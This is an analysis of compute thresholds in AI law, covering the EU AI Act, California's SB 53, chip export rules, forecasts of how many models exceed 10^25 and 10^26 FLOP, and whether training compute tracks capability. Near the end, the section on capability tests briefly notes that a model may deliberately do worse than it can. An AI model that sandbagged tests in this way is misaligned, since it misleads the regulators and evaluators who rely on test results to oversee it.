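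Several descriptions of the Korean rule confuse operations with operations per second. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as a speed of 10^26 operations per second, which would make the rule apply to nobody. The Asia Business Daily spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second but then correctly describes it as the total number of calculations in training.

### Number formats and chip exports

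None of these laws gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. The European annex explicitly tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The American texts refer only to "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a possible gap, since some chips can also run neural networks using integers. The EU's Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations, so a provider that trained with integers might argue that its training didn't count, though the Commission would surely object.

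For a given model and dataset, the format doesn't change the total. What changes is how much a developer can do with the same machines. This table shows the work of 10,000 B300 chips in 30 days, assuming 40% utilisation in every format and a 4-bit speed three times the 8-bit speed:

| Number format | Operations in 30 days | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 5.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
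| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

Only the 4-bit run passes 10^26 operations. If lawmakers had multiplied each operation by its number of bits, the 16-bit and 8-bit runs would have had the same total, and the 4-bit run's total would have been 1.5 times the 16-bit run's instead of six times.

American export controls on chips do use such a weighting. In its October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department measured a chip by its "total processing performance":

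total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step is two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest result counts. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the rule's main limit of 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The H20, the slower chip for China, scores about 2,400. (A second test in the rule, for chips below the main limit, also considered the size of the chip.)

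Epoch AI uses the same multiplication for its price-performance figures. It makes sense for chips because a manufacturer could otherwise raise or lower a chip's score by changing the number format on the data sheet. The format still has some effect, as a B300 scores about 40,000 with 8-bit numbers and 59,000 with 4-bit ones.

For models, the case for weighting is weaker. If a developer trains equally good models in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, with the same data and number of parameters, the 16-bit model would have twice the weighted total but the same unweighted total. The unweighted total therefore better suits a law on model capabilities.

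### Which growth rate applies to which rule

All five rules on models use training compute, so the relevant statistic is the growth of frontier training compute, about 5 times a year. The EU's legal total could grow faster because it also includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer's training compute grows 5 times a year for two years, while the compute it uses to generate synthetic data that counts toward the total rises from 10% to 50% of training compute. Its EU total would grow 34-fold (5.8 times a year) instead of 25-fold, but the trend in Epoch AI's figures would not change.

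California and New York also count revenue, which has no fixed relation to compute. A developer can become "large" because its sales grow, even if it never trains a bigger model.

The cluster test in Biden's order concerned the speed of a single site. The closest statistic is the record for the largest data centre, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024. Chip export rules depend on the speed of individual chips. From Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to the GB300, bit-operations per second grew about 200-fold, or by a factor of roughly 1.8 a year. Growth in the world's total stock of chips doesn't bring any particular model, site or chip closer to a legal limit.

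None of the five model rules uses price-performance or effective compute, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have included a cost test. A developer that uses better methods to match a 10^25-operation model with a third of the operations therefore falls below the European threshold. The Act would not presume that the developer's model carried systemic risk, and the Commission would have to establish that from the model's capabilities or its effect on the market.

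## How many models a fixed threshold covers, and whether to move it

Training compute keeps growing while the legal thresholds stay where they are, so more models exceed them every year. Epoch AI's latest published list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries. A different counting rule gives a different number:

| Models counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 FLOP | 33 |
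| Only those with a "high-precision" estimate | 9 |
| All except two at exactly 10^25 | 31 |
| All except video models | 30 |
| All, plus those that Epoch AI can't rule out | 55 |

The two models at exactly 10^25 FLOP are Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. Their developer reported that training Inflection-2.5 took 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 10^25 instead because Inflection-2.5 beats Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25, so on these figures it would cover neither model.

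Counts also depend on when a new version is treated as a new model. Epoch AI's list leaves out fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B but has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably built on an earlier model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is stricter and counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. The Commission's guidelines also treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model.

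The Act covers only models on the EU market, so it doesn't apply to every model on the list. It doesn't cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, for example, and it didn't cover Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI listed it. Special rules apply to models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025, as nearly all of those on the list did.

Epoch AI has few compute estimates for newer models. An August 2026 table of its data has figures above 10^25 for three models released after the list ends: Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI grades all three estimates as speculative. The GPT-5 figure is slightly above the list's old estimate for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI had argued that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, is 3% below the threshold, but its estimate could be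 off by a factor of ten.

The same table has no compute figure for at least 15 of the larger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between August 2025 and June 2026, so the documented count of 36 excludes them. If all 15 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and each counts as a separate model, the total was at least 51 by June 2026.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to forecast these counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with the world's total AI compute and worked down to individual models.

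They assumed the total would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of 3.4, from Dean's forecast for AI 2027, and 6.3, the past growth in the combined training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They also assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and that each year's largest run would take between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

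Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller used about 9%. They found a similar pattern in every year from 2017 and assumed it would continue. They drew model sizes at random until each size group had used up its share of the compute, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

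| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The main numbers are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year. Models that are ten times smaller get about a tenth of the compute in total, so there are about as many of them. In the forecast, each tenfold range of sizes gains roughly 15 new models a year. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, the range between it and the threshold widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude, so each year should bring about 9 more new models (15 × 0.6) than the year before. The medians for the 10^25 threshold are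 close to this, with 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

Raising the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of growth in the number of models it covers. The median forecast is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check did not test it on new data. They also warn that their medians are probably too low, because Epoch AI's database of notable models omits many others. This omission matters less near the frontier, where most models are notable.

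Epoch AI published a forecast a month later, starting from the cost of the largest run instead of the world's total compute. It expected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figure for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database, so they aren't independent. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment stops growing, has 61 models by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 528. It reduced the assumed investment in its median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

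### The forecasts so far

At the end of 2025, 36 models were documented above 10^25, or 42 counting the six larger models from that year that have no estimate. Both numbers are within Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64. The total of 51 for June 2026 is also plausible, since the midpoint between their medians for 2025 and 2026 is 61. But if most of the new releases are updates of the same few models, the forecast was too high.

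Only Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 could have taken as little as 5 × 10^25. Three models would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of 10. The true number is probably higher, because most of the leading models have no estimates.

A third forecast gave ranges too wide to be wrong. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) projected how many models would be above 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the Commission doesn't necessarily share their views.

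### Thresholds that follow the largest run

If a regulator sets a threshold at the size of the largest training run, and that size grows at the headline rate of 5 times a year, the largest run will be ten times the threshold after about 17 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 5). This would take about 20 months at 4 times a year and 15 months at 6 times a year.

The EU's threshold was already below the frontier when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra that month, and its training run, the largest known at the time, took about 5 × 10^25 operations, or five times the threshold. Fourteen months later, Grok 3 took about 46 times the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 was also a fifth of the largest known run, Grok 4, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

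A regulator could avoid this drift by defining the threshold relative to the largest run, for example as a tenth of it. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. Their forecast is stable largely because they assumed that compute would always be divided among model sizes in the same way relative to the largest model. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

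A single very large run can also move a relative threshold suddenly. Before Grok 3, a tenth of the largest known run was 5 × 10^24 FLOP. When xAI released Grok 3, the threshold would have risen that day to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. A company halfway through a training run might find that its model was no longer covered, or that it had prepared for duties that no longer applied.

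Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would soften this by fixing the threshold for three months at a time. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend in frontier compute instead of a single record. Both approaches would still require knowing how large the biggest training runs are. The Commission is better placed than outsiders to know this, because providers have to send it their compute totals for models above 10^25 FLOP. But it might not learn of a larger model that a company never offers in Europe.

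### Two readings of Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", considering developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". One of these developments can be a reason to raise a threshold while the other is a reason to lower it.

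If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need fewer operations to reach that level. If it is meant to mark the most advanced models, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford 10^25 operations and the leaders can afford far more. Starting from 10^25 in December 2023, the two aims give very different thresholds three years later:

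| Aim | Rule | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability | Divide by 3 each year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Same position, at the headline growth rate | Multiply by 5 each year | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Same position, using known runs | A fifth of Grok 4 | 10^26 |

The first row assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. This is one of several estimates, and others would give a very different threshold.

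The case for lowering the threshold is based on how dangerous a model is in itself. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another company releases a better one. It may even become more dangerous, since by then more developers can build models like it, including some with weaker safeguards. Article 51(3)'s mention of algorithmic improvements also makes most sense if the threshold is meant to track danger. If lawmakers had wanted only to follow the largest training runs, they could have told the Commission to look at their size.

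But a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover many models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025. The threshold would also be less than four times the 10^23 that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Most general-purpose models would soon count as posing systemic risk, so the Act's distinction between the two groups would mean little.

Supporters of a higher threshold can point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can no longer qualify once others improve enough. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says an update would ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It adds that society may adapt to more advanced models, for example by building defences against them.

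Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and would rather regulators focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also argue that developers have generally used efficiency gains to train larger models, not to save compute. If a developer reached the frontier with much less compute, the Commission could still designate its model individually.

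The number of staff also matters. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, which would mean about one person for every two models. They expect 24 models above 10^26, which would mean three people for every two models. Some of these models won't be on the EU market, but evaluating the rest thoroughly would still take a lot of work.

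The case for raising the threshold is stronger on the wording alone, because both the definition of high-impact capabilities and the phrase "state of the art" refer to a moving frontier. But the safety argument for lowering it still applies. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to rely on individual designations to cover capable models trained with less compute, and each designation also takes staff time.

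The Commission could also keep a compute threshold and add others. Article 51(3) lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators for capabilities, and its questions and answers mention "additional thresholds". The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a similar suggestion, made after DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

### The dispute in Brussels

In a paper dated January 20, 2025, before the duties on developers began, France called on the Commission to review the threshold urgently and update it by August 2 of that year, according to the regulatory news service MLex. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 ×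 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from both.

Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as governments with companies to protect, supported revising the threshold. The experts also wanted providers to have a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, and its Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues in October.

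The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. In 2025 it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which led to the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act. Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

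The threshold review has moved more slowly. In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission listed it among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This seems awkward, because a higher compute threshold would make those criteria more important. The Commission would have to use them for capable models that fell below the new threshold.

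In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, and described the choice as one between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable. Enforcement began that August, 32 months after the political agreement, with the threshold still at 10^25. At the headline rate of 5 times a year, the largest run would have grown about 70-fold in that time, but the largest known run had grown tenfold.

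### California's annual review

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions. Changing the 10^26 threshold would still take another act of the legislature.

The law states the purpose of an update more clearly than Article 51(3) does. The definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a reason to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. The department also has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a fixed number over a fraction of the largest run, because a developer might not know the size of the largest run, and that size could change during training.

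Annual reviews may still be too infrequent to keep a fixed threshold close to the frontier. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year, a threshold that starts at a fifth of the largest run will be a twenty-fifth of it by the next review. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, and the largest run would then grow about 2.2-fold between reviews. The first Californian review is less urgent, since Grok 4 is still the largest known run and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is only 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81.

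## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

Moving a compute threshold helps only if training compute still separates the most capable models from the rest. Training compute has become a less reliable indicator of capability since late 2024, when developers began to get large gains from reasoning training and from letting models run longer on each answer.

### Compute as a first filter

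Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available way to pick out models for closer inspection. It correlates with capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they plan runs costing tens of millions of dollars in advance. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer can deliberately fail a capability test without weakening its model.

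Training compute is only an indirect indicator of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is perfect. For example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

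Heim and Koessler therefore want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and would let a developer drop the precautions if the tests went well. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Having that many users is a reason to investigate whether a platform is harmful, though it doesn't prove that it is.

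### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which warned that developers might game the thresholds instead of reducing risks.

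Much of the essay is about small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Llama 3 8B also beats the older Llama 2 70B, and according to Epoch AI the two took almost the same compute to train (7.2 × 10^23 and 8.1 × 10^23 operations), because Meta trained the smaller model on over seven times as much text.

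Other comparisons do weaken the case for using training compute to identify the most capable models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 took 1.3 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 16 times as many and scored 33%. Heim and Koessler reply that methods improve gradually, so a regulator has time to adjust the threshold.

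Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but many abilities improve irregularly or in apparent jumps. None of the governments that chose 10^25 or 10^26 explained why risk should start there. Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty but draw the opposite conclusion, that larger models should be tested because nobody knows what they will be able to do. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

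Some objections concern how to count training compute. Hooker asks whether to count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model (each expert is a part of the model that handles only some tokens) or only the active ones, and recommends counting them all. A count of the operations performed in training already includes every expert, since each adds to the total whenever it processes a token. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little while training compute grows fourfold a year. The European guidelines have since settled many of these questions.

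Two models can also have the same training compute and very different risks, for instance if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold only selects models for examination, which should reveal the difference. They would base most AI rules on something other than compute. For example, rules against discrimination in hiring should depend on how an employer uses a model.

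Heim and Koessler's reply is weakest for biology. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold for biological models in President Biden's order by a factor of six, but in Hooker's view it did not clearly pose a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid that lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for biological models, because specialised biological tools use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality.

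Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. This is probably true for developers just above the threshold, but the effect on others is likely to be small because compute is so expensive that they already have a strong reason to save it.

### Gains that the totals understate or leave out

The debate between Hooker and Heim and Koessler took place just before the first reasoning models. In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter looked at the question again in a joint article. They estimate that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Their main example of what changed is a pair of OpenAI models:

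| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

The scores in the comparison are measurements, but the compute figures are guesses. They are based on the belief that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. No public information was available to confirm either point.

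If they are right, pre-training could not have produced this gain for the same money. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 operations. At that rate, 10% more pre-training would add about half a point (12 × log10 1.1), and a gain of 29 points would take about 260 times as much compute.

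The 260-fold gain is a rough extrapolation, and part of it came from o1-high using far more compute for each answer, not from training. It is still well above the 5- to 20-fold gain that Heim and Koessler cited for post-training. They suggested that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. On these two tests, post-training came close to doing so. However, reasoning training works best on tests with clear right answers, so the gain on other tasks may be much smaller.

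DeepSeek's R1-Zero similarly improved its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The European and Californian compute totals count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training. The joint article estimates that compute for reasoning training grows roughly tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute, it would catch up within five months, and after that it could grow only as fast as developers' budgets. A simple sum understates the capability of reasoning models most while reasoning training still uses little compute.

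Some other compute may not be counted at all. For example, when a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the European rules don't count the compute used to train the large model. Meta made the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in Epoch AI's tests the August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, against 45% for the February version of Pro. The difference is within the margin of error, but the scores show how close a distilled model can come to the larger one.

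Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers estimate that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and they call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The EU would count this compute if the data weren't public. Newer methods are harder to classify. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

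Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, can also take a lot of compute to train and run. OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The joint article gives no compute figure for them, and the EU doesn't count the compute used to train them. OpenAI's o3 also does significantly better with tools than without, even though tools need no training compute.

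The writers expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute, so compute thresholds are still useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny. But they doubt that raising or lowering the threshold is enough, since nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to capability.

### How closely compute and capability are related

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by three MIT researchers, is the largest study of the question, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 45% among models from major developers. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between individual models. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile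 of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, a larger gap than the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

The study's more striking result, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. It compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, and puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate was 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times lower, and its later remarks on cost suggest roughly 2 × 10^26. If the study's slope relating compute to performance stayed the same, compute would explain about 60% of the improvement with the first Epoch figure and 75% with the second, instead of all of it. The slope might also change with different inputs. But when the study left out all estimates from the source of its GPT-4.5 figure, compute was still the largest cause of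 progress at the frontier.

They also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the main factor. Denain also had to leave out o1 and many other top models for lack of compute estimates. Both studies therefore omit many of the models most likely to weaken the correlation.

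The Epoch Capabilities Index includes reasoning models. Its method doesn't assume any link between capability and compute, as Ho and colleagues explain, so a correlation isn't built in. This table sets Epoch AI's scores, as they stood at the end of 2025, beside its estimates of training compute:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121 |
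| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |

Among these nine models, the score has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the logarithm of training compute, but about 0.9 with release date. Adding eight smaller models, trained with between 4 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^24 operations, raises the correlation with compute to about 0.8. Compute therefore predicts scores quite well across all seventeen models, but it is a poor guide to which of the larger ones is best. The sample is small, and several of the compute figures are speculative. Errors in those figures would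 by themselves weaken the correlation.

In studies that cover several years, release date makes the relationship between training compute and capability look stronger than it is. A forum analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared training compute with METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. Models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long. At that rate, compute growth of 5 times a year would make tasks 3.1 times as long each year, close to the 3.3 times implied by METR's seven-month doubling time. But any two quantities that grew steadily over the same years would form a neat line when plotted against each other.

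The pace of progress has also changed without a matching change in the compute trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### Capable models below the threshold

A threshold doesn't have to rank the models above it, so it matters more whether it misses capable models below it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That rule was no longer reliable by 2025, since GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. Both models were still far above the 10^25 threshold, however.

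DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious problem for the European threshold. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, V3, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If reinforcement learning added a fifth, as it did for R1-Zero, the total was about 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. R1 still scored 139 on the index, about the same as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. It was only 3 points behind o1, the best model when R1 came out in January 2025, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

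Developers with less compute still seem to be somewhat behind. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

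According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. In cyber capabilities, they were six to seven months behind as of October. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model far above a compute threshold, a much cheaper model may have it within a year.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much less training compute some models need. A reader of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked whether the best open models really take about ten times less compute than closed ones. The reply was that the pattern probably reflects missing data, because there are so few compute figures for recent closed models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, but reliable training compute totals are also missing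 for these models, so the correlation between compute and capability can't be tested on them.

### Extra compute at inference

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses after training. The hypothetical model with 150 billion parameters needs about 1.5 × 10^14 operations for a short answer of 500 tokens, and 1.5 × 10^16 for an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer answer may be far better, but it would take almost 700 million such answers to use as much compute as the 10^25 operations of training.

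A user can also ask many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. Repeated sampling works only if someone can recognise the right answer. A hacker can run an attack to see whether it works, but checking a recipe for a biological weapon would take a laboratory.

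Longer prompts have a similar effect. Hooker points out that a user can paste sensitive biological data into a model that wasn't trained on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning among the main weaknesses of training thresholds.

A model below a training threshold can match one above it if its user pays for more inference compute per answer. The same model can also perform at different levels depending on how much inference it uses. Epoch AI's index lists many models with the setting used in the tests, such as "GPT-5 (high)" or "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)". A regulator that tests a model has to decide how much inference to allow, and a criminal or a foreign government might pay for more than that.

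Adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't make it a reliable measure of capability, because the inference compute used over a model's life depends mostly on how many people use the model. A limit on compute per answer would track capability more closely, but a company can enforce it only on its own servers. People who download an open model can run it for as long as they like.

### What the alternatives would measure

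| Measure | What it picks out | What it misses | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest training runs | Efficient and distilled models | Before training |
| Effective compute | Models that would have needed a large run with older methods | Gains with no equivalent in compute, such as tools | After training |
| Capability tests | Models that can do the tested tasks | Untested or hidden abilities | During and after training |
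| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Capable models from small companies | Once a year |
| Research spending | Companies with large research programmes | Small teams that build on others' models | When accounts come out |
| Number of users | Widely used models | Dangerous models with few users | After release |

Effective compute adjusts training compute to account for better methods, but calculating it always requires some measure of performance. If a regulator uses loss, the result is a poor guide to practical abilities. If the regulator uses a benchmark, the result is only a test score converted into operations, and the conversion depends on uncertain estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation, though they think companies can use it internally.

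Capability tests are the closest measure of what regulators care about. They can show that a model has an ability, but rarely that it lacks one, because a small change in the prompt can change the result. A developer may also choose convenient tests, and a model may deliberately do worse than it can. General scores can hide specific abilities, so a regulator worried about biological weapons needs tests of biology. In Epoch AI's data, individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the overall index, but the lowest was 0.46.

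California uses revenue to identify large developers, but revenue only indicates which companies can afford the cost of regulation and gives no information about their models. Research spending is more informative because it includes the cost of teacher models, synthetic data, reward models and failed experiments, which a training compute total can leave out. But few companies publish it. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) disclosed their research compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. Even with these figures, Epoch AI had to assume that spending in one period went into models released a quarter later. A rule based on spending would also cover everything a big company makes, including harmless small models.

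The number of users helps identify a different kind of risk, the harm from failures in a system that many people rely on. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Hooker proposes combining several measures into a risk index and examining the top 5–10% of models each year. The index could include tests for the risks that a government has named. The percentage is harder to defend because it depends on which models are counted. The leaderboard behind much of the MIT data had more than 4,000 models, so 5% would be over 200. Anyone could raise that number by uploading more variants of small models.

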